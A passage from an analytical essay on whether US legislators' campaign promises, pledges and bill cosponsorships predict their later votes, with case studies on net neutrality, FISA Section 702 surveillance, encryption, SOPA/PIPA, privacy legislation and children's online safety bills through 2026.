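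This is a selection effect, since the signers were likely to lose anyway. Researchers would need to compare signers with similar challengers in similar districts who hadn't signed to find out whether the pledge lost them votes. Even then, a promise that candidates announced in the last days of a campaign could hardly have had a measurable effect. CCIA cited exit polls in which voters named the economy and jobs as their main concerns.

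Supporters of the rules also drew conclusions that the election results don't justify. CCIA pointed out that all 32 Democrats who had written to the FCC in favor of reclassification won reelection, while more than a third of the 73 who had written against it lost. But the opponents included many conservative Democrats, who tend to hold seats that Republicans can win, and the 32 supporters probably held safer seats. Eight years later, in a good year for Democrats, Free Press' *Net Neutrality Supporters Win Big in the House* (2018) celebrated the reelection of all 160 House Democrats who had supported restoring the rules and were running again. Neither these wins nor the 95 defeats in 2010 are good evidence of how net neutrality affects elections.

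All 95 signers lost, so none of them voted in the new Congress. The pledge therefore also gives forecasters no evidence of whether the signers would have kept their word.

Kuster ran again in 2012 and won. In April 2019 she voted for the Save the Internet Act, keeping her promise on the clearest vote available. But House Democrats voted for the bill 231 to 0, so the pledge added nothing to what a signer's party already predicted. It might have been informative in 2006, when 58 Democrats voted against Markey's amendment and a signature could have shown which side of the party a candidate was on.

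Before the 2014 European Parliament elections, European Digital Rights, an association of 35 civil rights groups, similarly asked candidates to promise to abide by a ten-point charter that included net neutrality. Voters could sign a matching promise to vote for candidates who had signed. Early in the campaign, nearly 30 candidates and more than 350 voters had signed, according to IAPP's *Politicians, Voters Sign Pledge To Protect Digital Privacy*.

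The Parliament approved EU-wide net neutrality rules in October 2015 as part of a telecoms regulation. The vote on the final text is a poor test of the pledge, because digital rights groups thought the text too weak and wanted amendments to strengthen it. A signer who voted for the amendments could then reasonably have accepted the final text as better than nothing or rejected it as inadequate. A fair test would need to give most weight to the amendments and compare signers with others in the same party group. Otherwise, it would have the same problem as Kuster's vote.

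### The 2018 petition and the Republicans who crossed over

In May 2018, the day after the Senate passed a resolution to restore the rules, Representative Mike Doyle, a Pennsylvania Democrat, filed a discharge petition to force a House vote on it. The petition needed 218 signatures. By mid-July it had 176, and Mike Coffman, a Republican who represented suburbs of Denver, was about to sign (Free Press (2018)). On December 20, a day before the deadline, it was 36 short, according to Common Dreams' *'Pressure Reaching Boiling Point' as Congress Has Just 24 Hours* (2018). The two latest signers were Democrats, Mary Gay Scanlon of Pennsylvania and Brenda Jones of Michigan, who had just won a special election (Fight for the Future's *Pressure mounts on hold-out Democrats with one day left* (2018)).

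Three days earlier, Common Dreams (2018) had listed 16 House Democrats who had not signed. Advocates blamed telecom donations for the missing signatures. Less than four months later, no Democrat voted against the Save the Internet Act, so any of the 16 still in the House voted for it or missed the vote. Not signing was therefore poor evidence of how a member would vote once party leaders brought a bill to the floor. Signing was stronger evidence, but most signers were Democrats who would have supported the bill anyway.

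Republicans who crossed over are more interesting for forecasting, because predictions based on party are by definition wrong about them. Susan Collins of Maine was the only Republican expected to join the Democrats in the 2018 Senate vote, but John Kennedy of Louisiana and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska did too (Jefferson Public Radio, 2018). After the vote, Collins said she had "long supported common-sense regulations" to stop providers from prioritizing some content (Benton Institute's *An Historic Vote for Net Neutrality in the Senate*). Her stated view is consistent with her vote, although she described it as long-standing only after voting.

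All three Republican senators who voted yes complained about broadband in their home states, according to Telecompetitor's *Senate Net Neutrality Vote Aims to Reinstate Rules*. Those complaints might have hinted at their votes, but many other Republican senators from rural states with poor internet service voted no.

In the House, the two Republicans who broke with their party had earlier taken the opposite position in writing. Coffman and Bill Posey of Florida both signed the 2010 Republican letter against reclassification (Barton, Stearns and colleagues, 2010). Coffman signed Doyle's petition in 2018 and put forward his own bill, the 21st Century Internet Act, the same day (The Washington Times, 2018). He lost his seat that November. In 2019 Posey was the only Republican to vote for the Save the Internet Act (Broadband Breakfast, *House Passes Democrats’ Net Neutrality Measure on Almost-Completely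 Partisan Lines*, 2019).

Like the Democrats, the Republican signers had wanted Congress to decide on any such change, so Coffman and Posey could claim they had objected only to the FCC acting alone. But nobody reading the letter in 2010 would have singled them out from its 171 signers. Apart from Posey, the signers still in the House in 2019 voted as the letter would have predicted, but their party label would have predicted the same votes.

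A questionnaire would probably have been no better at finding the exceptions. In 2018 Republicans generally said they supported net neutrality but not under Title II (Benton Institute's *Net Neutrality CRA Teed up in House*), so members who voted no could have answered yes when asked whether they supported net neutrality. Only a question about Title II, or about restoring the 2015 rules, would have separated the two sides, and few voters would have understood it. Early in a debate over technology, candidates can often agree on a popular principle, but their support for it stops predicting their votes when the parties split over how to enforce it.

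### Where the issue stands

The FCC, again under Democratic control, restored the rules in 2024. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals struck them down. The judges held that broadband is an "information service" under the Communications Act, so the FCC cannot regulate providers as common carriers. The ruling did not strike down state net neutrality laws, such as California's.

Unless the Supreme Court reads the law differently, the FCC can bring back national rules of this kind only if Congress changes the statute. Green and the other signers wanted that direction from Congress in 2010, but most of them have since left office. If a bill to restore the 2015 rules reached the floor in 2027, party would probably predict all but a few votes.

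## Surveillance and encryption: what changed after the election

The parties settled on opposite sides of net neutrality within a few years of the first vote. They have never divided that way on how far the government may go in reading private messages, so a member's own earlier position should be a better guide to the vote. But classified briefings, leadership posts and terrorist attacks can change a member's mind.

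Much of the debate concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008. It lets intelligence agencies collect the emails and calls of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, puts the number of targets at nearly 350,000 a year. When targets communicate with Americans, the agencies collect those messages too, and officials can then search the collected data for an American's name or email address. Critics call this a backdoor search and want a judge to approve it first. Supporters say a warrant rule could stop analysts from finding a plot in data the government already holds. Congress has always set an expiry date for the law, so members have to vote on it again every few years.

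A related dispute concerns encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The FBI has long wanted a way into encrypted messages and devices, and in early 2016 Apple refused to help it unlock a phone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. Companies and many security researchers argue that any deliberate weakness will eventually let in criminals and foreign spies as well.

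### A filibuster promise and a classified briefing

The 2008 law also protected telephone companies from lawsuits over their help with the Bush administration's warrantless wiretapping. In October 2007 Barack Obama, then a senator seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, promised to support a filibuster of any bill that gave the companies this immunity. The promise was unusually precise, since he named both the provision and what he would do about it.

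On June 20, 2008, Obama announced his support for a surveillance bill that gave telecom companies immunity, about two hours after the House passed it, according to a chronology on Daily Kos, a liberal blog. He had secured the nomination earlier that month. "It is not all that I would want," he wrote, in a statement excerpted by EFF, a digital rights group, but he thought the threats were too serious to delay the new powers. He also promised to monitor the program as president. On July 9 he backed an amendment to remove the immunity, which failed. He then voted to end debate and to pass the bill, which the Senate approved 69 to 28 (Common Dreams, 2008). John McCain's campaign accused him of reversing himself, and PolitiFact agreed.

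Obama could fairly say that he still opposed immunity, and his vote on the amendment supports that. But he dropped his promise to block a whole bill over it. A forecaster relying on a questionnaire that asked whether he favored immunity would have been right about his vote on the amendment and wrong about the two votes that mattered most. Candidates rarely have to say how much they would give up for a position, but members of Congress have to decide that when they vote on a large bill.

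His stated reason was the threat to the country, but he had known about that threat in October 2007. Since then the bill had changed, and his audience had widened from Democratic primary voters to the whole electorate. The record doesn't show how much each of these mattered.

As a member of the House Judiciary Committee, Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, wanted a warrant requirement for searches of Section 702 data about Americans. He became Speaker in October 2023, and on April 12, 2024, he voted against a House amendment that would have imposed one. The amendment failed on a 212 to 212 tie. Speakers often don't vote, and if Johnson hadn't, it would have passed by one vote.

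Johnson was open about having changed his mind. He told reporters that he had seen "terrible abuses" by the FBI while on the Judiciary Committee, but that a confidential briefing he received as Speaker gave him "a different perspective" (The Hill's *Johnson shifts from FISA critic to champion as Speaker*). He wouldn't say what he had learned, according to The Washington Times (2024). Fox News reported, citing a source in a closed meeting, that he also thought the amendment's exceptions might be too narrow and hard to apply. A member could object to the exceptions and still favor warrants in principle.

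The briefing may well have persuaded Johnson, though outsiders can't check. But he had also become Speaker, and a Speaker has to get a renewal through the House and keep the support of the intelligence agencies' allies in his party. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, has sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee since 2001 and has presumably heard many such briefings, yet he voted against the 2008 law and against renewing it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Johnson said that briefings had changed opinions "both ways." A forecaster in 2022 could not have known what Johnson would hear in the briefing, but could have guessed that a critic who became Speaker would be under pressure to defend the program.

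### One amendment, three votes

The House also voted three times on almost the same text, so the votes can be used to test how events affect members' positions. In June 2014, a year after Edward Snowden leaked documents about the National Security Agency's surveillance, Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to the annual defense spending bill. One half barred the government from spending money to search Section 702 data for Americans' information without a warrant or similar court order. The other half barred the NSA and the CIA from requiring or asking companies to alter their products to make surveillance easier.

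The House adopted the amendment by 293 to 123 in 2014 and by 255 to 174 in 2015. On June 16, 2016, four days after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida, it rejected the amendment by 198 to 222. The wording of the 2014 and 2016 versions differs only in how they cite other laws, as the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2015* (2014) and *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2017* (2016) show.

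The 2014 party splits below come from Daily Kos' *Reps Lofgren D and Massie R Lead Bipartisan Passage of Amendment*, the 2015 yes votes from The Washington Times (2015), and the 2016 splits from ProPublica's *House Vote 321*. The 2015 no votes are calculated from the number of members in each party.

| Vote | Republicans for and against | Democrats for and against | Wrong guesses from party alone |
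|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | 135–94 | 158–29 | 123 of 416 |
| June 2015 | 109–134 | 146–40 | 149 of 429 |
| June 2016 | 72–168 | 126–54 | 126 of 420 |

Guessing from party would have been wrong for 30 to 35 percent of the votes, compared with 2 percent on net neutrality in 2011. Knowing individual members' positions could therefore have been very useful here, provided those positions lasted.

Many members changed their votes on the amendment. Comparing the names from the 2014 vote with the Congressional Record for June 11, 2015, and ProPublica's list of those who missed the 2016 vote shows that 341 members voted yes or no all three times. Of these, 240 voted yes in 2014. Only 198 House members voted yes in 2016, so at least 42 of the 240 must have switched to no. The true number is higher because newcomers cast some of the 198 votes, probably including Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who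 entered the House in 2015 and cosponsored the amendment the following year.

At least 41 of the switchers were Republicans. The 341 included 113 Republicans who had voted yes in 2014, but only 72 Republicans in the whole House voted yes in 2016. More than a third of the 113 therefore abandoned the position they had taken on the same text two years earlier.

At most 299 of the 341 members, or 88 percent, repeated their 2014 votes. Predictions based on party alone were right for 70 percent of the votes in 2016, so a member's 2014 vote was the better predictor unless more than about 100 of the 341 switched.

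The Orlando nightclub shooting is the obvious explanation for the defeat, and members of both camps treated it as decisive. Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican who had voted yes in 2014, argued against the amendment in 2016 as a member of the Intelligence Committee. He told the House it would prevent analysts from searching the database for the names of the attacker, his wife or even the nightclub. Massie answered that they could get a warrant. Bob Goodlatte, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, said the amendment's exceptions did not allow such a search. Devin Nunes, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, made a similar argument in a letter to members, which EFF called false. "I think it was about Orlando and a stronger disinformation campaign from the committee," Massie told HuffPost.

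But Republican support had begun to fall before Orlando, dropping from 59 percent in 2014 to 45 percent in 2015, and then to 30 percent in 2016. Part of the first drop came from the new members who arrived in January 2015, but at least eight Republicans who had voted yes in 2014 voted no the next year, including Brad Wenstrup of Ohio and Rob Woodall of Georgia. Don Young, an Alaska Republican, moved from no to yes. The attacks in Paris and San Bernardino also came between the 2015 and 2016 votes, so Orlando probably accounts for less than half of the Republican decline. It may still have been enough to defeat the amendment, which would have passed if 13 members had switched from no to yes.

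Voting yes in 2014 and 2015 may also have been easy. Both times, as HuffPost noted, negotiators removed the amendment from the final spending deal. Members could support it, please voters who were angry about the NSA, and expect it not to become law. The 2014 vote came shortly after the Snowden scandal, so some of the later decline in support may have been members returning to their earlier views.

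The three votes are weak evidence about encryption specifically, because members could not vote on the warrant rule and the encryption rule separately. In the 2016 debate, every member who spoke against the amendment talked about searches of the database or the proper way to change the law, and none defended asking companies to weaken their products.

### Members who did not move

Massie, Lofgren and Wyden have held essentially the same position for over a decade. Lofgren was pushing for strong encryption in the 1990s. Massie still wanted a warrant rule in June 2026, when he told his party's leaders to include one "if you want Republicans to pass this bill." A forecaster needs a sign of this consistency that was visible beforehand, because it is easy to find things the three have in common after the fact.

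During the 2014 debate on the Massie-Lofgren amendment, Lofgren named its 16 leading supporters, including herself and Massie. Two of them, Rush Holt and Tom Petri, had left the House by 2016. Of the other 14, all but Mark Sanford of South Carolina sponsored the amendment again when Massie reintroduced it in 2016, three days after the Orlando shooting. Six of the seven Republicans remaining in the group were sponsors again, while at most 72 of the 113 Republicans who had voted yes in 2014 did so in 2016.

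The numbers are small, and some sponsors may have signed on before the shooting and not wanted to withdraw. Still, the gap is consistent with many of the yes votes coming from members who went along with a popular amendment, while the sponsors had spent time on the subject. Sulkin's study of campaign ads suggests something similar about winners who work on an issue, though she measured activity rather than votes. The sponsors had also taken a public position on a question that most of their colleagues considered once a year, in a ten-minute debate.

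The sponsors gave reasons that were less likely to change with the news. Massie and Ted Poe, a Texas Republican and former judge, relied on the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. The Orlando attack didn't change what the Constitution requires, but it would have given members who supported their amendment because the program seemed unnecessary a reason to reconsider. The sponsors also came from both parties and were voting to limit a program run by Barack Obama's administration, so dislike of the president is unlikely to explain the Democrats' votes.

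Sponsorship doesn't guarantee consistency either. Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, was among the sponsors in 2014 and 2016. On April 29, 2026, as chairman of the Judiciary Committee, he called up a three-year renewal of Section 702 on the House floor (Congressional Record, 2026), while privacy advocates in both parties were still asking for a warrant rule. Like Johnson, he by then had a job that involved getting the bill passed.

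### The 2026 renewal

The 2024 renewal lasted only two years, so Congress had to vote again in April 2026. The White House and Republican leaders wanted an 18-month extension without changes. A group of conservatives demanded a vote on warrants and threatened to defeat the rule for debate, on which Johnson could lose only two members (Axios, *Mike Johnson delays FISA renewal vote after conservative revolt*, 2026). On April 17, after an early-morning floor defeat, the House extended the law only to April 30 (Caldwell, *FISA Spy Powers Vote a Late-Night Trainwreck on House Floor*, 2026).

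On April 29 the House passed the three-year renewal by 235 to 191, with 22 Republicans voting against it and 42 Democrats for it (The Public's Radio, 2026). Leaders had to win over Republican holdouts on a procedural vote earlier that day (NOTUS). The Rules Committee had voted 7 to 4 against allowing a floor vote on Massie's proposal to bar agencies from targeting a foreigner when a significant purpose was to collect an American's messages (House Rules Committee, *Vote No. 282*). The next day Congress passed another short extension, to June 12. The House vote was 261 to 111 (Voteview, *119th Congress > House > Vote 515*, 2026).

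In early June, seven Republican senators joined Democrats to block a longer extension of the FISA surveillance program (CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026)). One was Rand Paul of Kentucky, a longtime critic of the program (Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026)). On June 11 a short-term extension failed in the House by 198 to 218, under a procedure that required a two-thirds majority. Seven Democrats voted for it and 19 Republicans voted against it (DeCamp's *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (2026)). The law was due to expire the next day, although there was debate over how much surveillance a lapse would stop (CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026)).

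Between the two House votes, Republican opponents fell only from 22 to 19, while Democratic supporters fell from 42 to seven. At least 35 Democrats who had voted for a three-year renewal in April therefore did not vote for a much shorter one six weeks later. Democrats largely withheld their votes because President Trump had appointed Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence, according to The Denver Gazette. Their leaders, including Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, also asked for significant reforms to protect Americans' privacy. Himes had voted against the Massie-Lofgren amendment in 2014.

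Himes's earlier votes gave no sign that he would help block an extension. He could reasonably say that the safety of a surveillance law depends on the people who run it. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, made a similar argument in April when he complained that the bill relied on the FBI director to police himself. But by the same reasoning, a member's vote on surveillance depends partly on who is president, which a candidate answering a questionnaire before a presidential election can't know.

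The change since 2024 fits this explanation. When the House renewed Section 702 under President Biden, 147 Democrats voted yes and 88 Republicans voted no. In April 2026, with Trump in office, only 42 Democrats voted yes and 22 Republicans voted no. Predicting votes from party alone would have been wrong for 15 percent of the votes in April 2026 and 6 percent in June, far fewer than on the Massie-Lofgren amendments. Section 702 might be turning into a party issue, but the minority party may also be less willing to trust the other side's president. If distrust of the president explains the shift, many of these members will change sides again after the next change of administration.

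Committed critics such as Massie and Paul opposed renewal under Trump as they had under Democratic presidents. Johnson kept the position he had taken as Speaker, which differed from the one he had held on the Judiciary Committee. Many Democrats voted differently than they had in 2024, though on a different bill. Their votes in June are hard to interpret because members who wanted warrants and members who objected only to Pulte both voted no.

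### A majority of cosponsors and no vote

In February 1997, Goodlatte introduced the Security and Freedom through Encryption Act, or SAFE, which would have loosened the government's restrictions on exporting strong encryption software. Technology companies said the restrictions handed the market to foreign competitors. The FBI strongly opposed the bill because it expected criminals and terrorists to use the software.

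In March 1998 Goodlatte told the House that SAFE had 250 cosponsors from both parties (Congressional Record's *The Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act* (1998)). The total reached 258, about 60 percent of them Republicans, according to ProPublica's *H.R.695*. SAFE never came to a floor vote, although a forecaster who counted cosponsors would have predicted that it would pass easily, since 218 votes are a majority of the full House.

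Gerald Solomon, the New York Republican who chaired the Rules Committee, thought the bill would endanger the public. His committee decided which bills reached the floor and on what terms, so a commentary on Mondaq (1997), a legal news site, correctly predicted that the bill would make little further progress. There were enough cosponsors to force a vote with a discharge petition, but they would have had to defy a committee chairman and their own leaders, which cosponsoring did not require.

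Lofgren and Goodlatte tried again in the next Congress, this time with the leaders of both parties among the original cosponsors, including Majority Leader Dick Armey and Minority Leader Richard Gephardt (RCR Wireless' *Bill to Relax Export Restrictions Is Re-Introduced*). That bill didn't get a floor vote either. In January 2000 the Clinton administration relaxed the export rules itself, which removed the main reason for the bill.

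Nobody knows how many of the 258 would have kept their word, because none of them had to vote. The two lead sponsors did vote on encryption in 2014, on opposite sides. Lofgren and Massie wrote the amendment against weakened products. Goodlatte spoke and voted against it, and he argued only about Section 702.

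## Online privacy and social media: whether the promised vote took place

Surveillance powers expire, so Congress has to vote on them every few years. No such deadline forces a vote on online privacy or social media, although candidates of both parties have promised action on these issues for years. Studies that compare campaign statements with roll calls leave out promises that never came to a vote. In *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals*, Burstein, Froese and Bauldry (2005) argue that research on Congress has a similar gap, because most of it covers the final stages of lawmaking and researchers know relatively little about bills that never get that far.

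A campaign promise leads to a matching vote only if Congress holds a roll call on the subject, the bill resembles what the candidate promised, and the member then votes accordingly. The chance of all three is

P(roll call) × P(text matches, given a roll call) × P(member votes as promised, given a matching text).

The Swiss studies give a rough estimate. About 24 percent of the questions came to a vote in nearly the same form, which covers the first two factors, and members then voted as they had said 86 percent of the time. Only about one answer in five (0.24 × 0.86 = 0.21) therefore led to a matching vote, mainly because most questions did not come to a vote in nearly the same form.

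### What cosponsoring a bill commits a member to

Cosponsoring a bill is the firmest position most members take before a vote, because it attaches their name to a specific text. It is also very common. Dobson and Lollis (2026) used more than 2.4 million cosponsorship decisions on 147,669 bills from 1983 to 2024 to score how often legislators join bills from the other party, overall and in 34 policy areas. These scores could show that a returning member is willing to cross party lines on a particular subject, which can't be seen from party label alone.

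In *Commitment and Consequences*, Bernhard and Sulkin (2013) studied all cosponsorship decisions in the House from 1989 to 2004. They argue that cosponsorship makes promises of support credible, which lets members strike deals with each other. If so, cosponsors should rarely vote against a bill, and colleagues should punish those who do. Cosponsors did rarely vote no, and those who did then found it harder to win support for their own bills.

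This punishment comes from colleagues, who notice a broken commitment even when voters don't. Campaign promises aren't enforced this way unless an interest group is keeping track. But cosponsors may also rarely vote no because leaders mostly schedule bills they expect to pass. Many of those bills are uncontroversial, so their cosponsors have no reason to back out. The low rate is therefore weaker evidence about how cosponsors vote on contested bills.

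Kirkland and Harden (2016), in *Representation, Competing Principals, and Waffling on Bills in US Legislatures*, studied "waffling," which they define as sponsoring or cosponsoring a bill and then voting against it on final passage. Using data from 46 state lower chambers and the US House, they found that legislators waffled most when their district and their party leaders wanted different things, as when a moderate district elects someone whose party leaders are far from the center. In the states, this effect was stronger in the majority party, especially where the majority had a lot of control over the agenda.

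The pattern in Congress differed from the one in the states. In the House of 2011–2012, minority Democrats were more likely to waffle the more ideologically extreme their districts were, while majority Republicans showed no such relationship. It is therefore risky to apply the details of the state findings to Congress. The general point, that a commitment is least reliable when party leaders oppose it, still agrees with the Swiss finding about members who disagree with their party group. In 2012, for example, eight Democratic cosponsors of a Federal Reserve transparency bill joined their leaders in voting against it, even though it passed by a wide margin.

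### Who changed, the member or the bill?

Jim Sensenbrenner, a Wisconsin Republican, introduced the USA Freedom Act in October 2013, a few months after the first stories based on Edward Snowden's leaks. Its main purpose was to stop the National Security Agency from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The House passed it on May 22, 2014, by 303 to 121, but Kirkland and Harden point out that 76 of its 152 cosponsors voted no.

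Members who had never cosponsored the bill were much more likely to vote for it than its cosponsors were. Of the 121 members who voted no, 76 were cosponsors and 45 were not. If all 152 cosponsors voted, 50 percent of them voted no, compared with 17 percent of the 272 other members who voted.

This happened because the text had changed. After two House committees approved the bill, party leaders and the Obama administration negotiated a new version. The committees' version had limited each request for records to a particular person, entity or account. The new version listed these only as examples of search terms, and critics feared that officials could use a whole city or postal code instead. Privacy groups and large technology companies withdrew their support. Justin Amash, a Michigan Republican who had helped draft the original, voted no because he thought the new bill wrote the spying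 program into law. Zoe Lofgren, the California Democrat behind the surveillance amendments of 2014 to 2016, also cosponsored the bill and voted against it.

Even the bill's full title changed. According to summaries on OnTheIssues, a site that tracks politicians' positions, the 2013 title included "Ending Eavesdropping, Dragnet-collection, and Online Monitoring," while a later version's title included "Ensuring Effective Discipline Over Monitoring."

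Most of the 76, then, had kept their positions while the bill changed. But the usual model of voting, in which members choose the option closer to their own position, would still have predicted a yes. Suppose surveillance policy lies on a line from 0 (least surveillance) to 1 (most), with existing law at 0.9, the original bill and its cosponsors at 0.2, and the weakened bill at 0.6. The squared distance from a cosponsor's position is 0.16 to the weakened bill and 0.49 to existing law, so a cosponsor should prefer the weakened bill. A member who voted no must have either thought the weakened bill was closer to existing law than this or rejected an improvement in the hope of a stronger one.

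Members vote against bills they prefer to existing law often enough to distort measures of their views. Harris Public Policy's *Why Roll Call Votes Don't Always Reveal What Lawmakers Believe* describes how Jeffrey B. Lewis and a University of Chicago colleague studied House votes from 1889 to 2022 with a model that allows for this "protest voting." The members who care most about a subject are probably the most likely to cast protest votes when leaders weaken a bill, and they are also the most likely to have campaigned on that subject.

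In other cases, members change their votes on a bill whose text has not changed. Mario Diaz-Balart, a Florida Republican, voted in 2019 for the Equality Act, which would ban discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity, and voted against it in 2021. He said he had pointed out severe flaws the first time and Democratic leaders had not fixed them. Republican support fell from eight votes to three, according to Roll Call's *Why some Republicans switched votes on bills they previously supported* (2021). Three of the eight had retired, so two of the five who remained switched. In 2019 the Republican Senate was certain to ignore the bill, whereas in 2021 Democrats controlled the Senate. Voting yes may have been easier in 2019 because the vote had no consequences, though Diaz-Balart did not give that as a reason.

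### Sponsors who withdrew before the vote

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate were meant to cut off foreign websites that offered pirated films and music. They would have let courts order search engines, payment companies and, in the original versions, internet providers to stop dealing with those sites. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved PIPA without opposition in May 2011, and about 40 senators cosponsored it. SOPA's supporters seemed to have the votes in the House committee too. Mel Watt, a North Carolina Democrat who backed the bill, admitted during the debate that he didn't understand much of the technology.

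On January 18, 2012, Wikipedia and thousands of other websites blacked out their pages or covered them with protest messages, and millions of people contacted Congress. That day at least five Republican cosponsors of PIPA, including Marco Rubio of Florida, Roy Blunt of Missouri and Orrin Hatch of Utah, dropped their support. Two days later, Senate Majority Leader Harry Reid called off the cloture vote he had set for January 24, and the House sponsor, Lamar Smith, shelved SOPA, so neither bill came to a floor vote.

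The cosponsors were sincere enough to put their positions in writing, and most had held them for months. But they took those positions when hardly any voters were paying attention, and few had studied the bill's side effects. A forecaster who counted cosponsors and committee votes in December 2011 would have predicted easy passage in the Senate. The piracy bills failed because cosponsors withdrew their support, unlike the SAFE encryption bill of the 1990s, which a committee chairman blocked despite its cosponsors.

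The withdrawals also show a limit to the commitment that Bernhard and Sulkin describe. They studied members who voted no, so their data would miss a cosponsor who withdrew early enough to help prevent a vote. *Timing Their Positions*, a study of state legislatures, found that electoral vulnerability, partisanship and events in the chamber all influence when legislators sign on to a bill. Early signatures on an obscure technical bill are therefore probably weaker evidence than signatures that members add, or keep, once the public has noticed the bill.

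### A privacy law that both parties want

Few candidates oppose protecting personal data online, but the United States has no general privacy law covering what companies collect. Congress has held roll-call votes on narrower questions, the most important of which was whether to repeal a rule.

On October 27, 2016, 12 days before the election, the FCC adopted rules that required internet providers to get customers' consent before using or selling sensitive data such as their browsing history. Almost no candidate could have campaigned on them. Republicans in Congress then used a Congressional Review Act resolution to cancel the rules. The Senate approved it by 50 to 48 on March 23, 2017, and the House by 215 to 205 five days later. No Democrat voted for it, and the only Republicans who voted against it were 15 House members. Someone guessing from party would therefore have been right about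 all 98 Senate votes and wrong about 15 of the 420 House votes, or 3.6 percent.

Republicans who voted to cancel the rules argued that the Federal Trade Commission should police the whole industry and that the FCC had singled out internet providers while leaving Google and Facebook alone. Marsha Blackburn, then a Republican representative from Tennessee, sponsored the House version of the resolution. Less than two months after the vote, she introduced a bill that would have required both internet providers and websites to get consent before using sensitive data. The bill never came to a vote, so there is no way to check how many of her colleagues meant what they had said. A candidate who campaigned for online privacy could have voted either way on the resolution without contradiction, and party predicted the vote so well that a campaign statement could hardly have improved the forecast.

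Congress came closest to passing a general privacy law in 2022. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a compromise between senior Democrats and Republicans, cleared the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 20 by 53 to 2. The two no votes came from California Democrats Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, who objected that the bill would override stronger protections in their state. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, raised the same concern in September and never scheduled a floor vote. In the Senate, Commerce Committee chair Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, did not support the bill.

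A new bill in 2024, this time with Cantwell as a coauthor, ran into opposition from House Republican leaders. The committee's chairwoman canceled the session at which members would have voted on it. The House did pass two narrower privacy bills that spring. One, which stopped data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries, passed 414 to 0 and later became law. The other, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would have barred government agencies from buying data that they otherwise need a warrant to get. It passed 219 to 199 and then stalled in the Senate. The conservative group FreedomWorks used that House vote in grading members (FreedomWorks' *Compare House Key Votes*).

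House Republicans tried again in 2026 with the SECURE Data Act, which would replace 22 state laws with a national standard. *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (IANS, 2026) reports that supporters want one set of rules so that businesses can comply more easily, while Democrats and privacy advocates think the bill would weaken state protections and favor large technology companies. *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* (Law360) describes the same division at a House hearing in June.

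All three general bills raised the question of whether federal law should preempt state privacy laws. A candidate can support "a national privacy law" without stating a position on preemption, the position that would most affect the vote. The other recurring dispute is whether people should be able to sue companies themselves. Candidates have little reason to bring up either question, because any answer would upset someone who likes the general promise.

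### Children's online safety

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would give social media platforms a "duty of care," a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders and depression. Blackburn, by then a senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in February 2022. On July 30, 2024, the Senate passed it 91 to 3, together with a children's privacy bill. Rand Paul, Ron Wyden and Mike Lee voted no. With so few dissenters, campaign statements could not have predicted the votes much better than a guess that everyone would vote yes.

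The House never voted on that text. A House committee approved a revised version in September 2024, but Speaker Mike Johnson had doubts about its effect on free speech, and the Congress ended without a floor vote. House members who had promised to support KOSA had no chance to vote for it on the floor.

The House held a roll-call vote on the subject in 2026, but on a different bill. The Energy and Commerce Committee had combined 12 bills into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act and approved it in March on a party-line vote. In June the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed on a compromise that added privacy protections for minors and let states keep stricter laws. The House passed the bill on June 29 by 267 to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). House leaders used a fast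 procedure that bars floor amendments and requires two-thirds of those voting, which in this case was 256 votes.

The KIDS Act contains a version of KOSA, but it replaces the duty of care with a requirement that platforms have "reasonable policies" against certain harms. Speaker Mike Johnson's office celebrated the House's passage of "landmark legislation" (*House Passes KIDS Act to Protect Children, Teens Online*, 2026). Blumenthal had already called the revised bill "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*, 2026), and Blackburn also opposed it.

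The 117 no votes are hard to compare with earlier statements because advocates for parents thought the bill too weak, while free-speech groups thought it went too far. Joe Mullin argued on Techdirt that it would push platforms to check every user's age and so collect more personal data. A candidate who had promised to protect both children and privacy could have voted either way. Members also could not offer amendments on the floor, so no separate vote showed where they stood on the duty of care, the main dispute.

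In August a Senate committee unanimously approved KOSA (Hagen 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Blumenthal then asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, shortly before members left to campaign for the midterms. Paul blocked it by objecting, which was predictable from his 2024 vote. *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (Roll Call 2026) reports that members of both chambers now describe the duty of care as a red line.

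The same article describes a promise by Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, to seek a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. The committee replaced the ban with a rule that platforms must get parents' consent before processing the data of users under 16. Houchin then introduced a new bill to ban the accounts, with Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, as cosponsor. Her position had hardly changed, but her colleagues had voted only on the milder consent rule.

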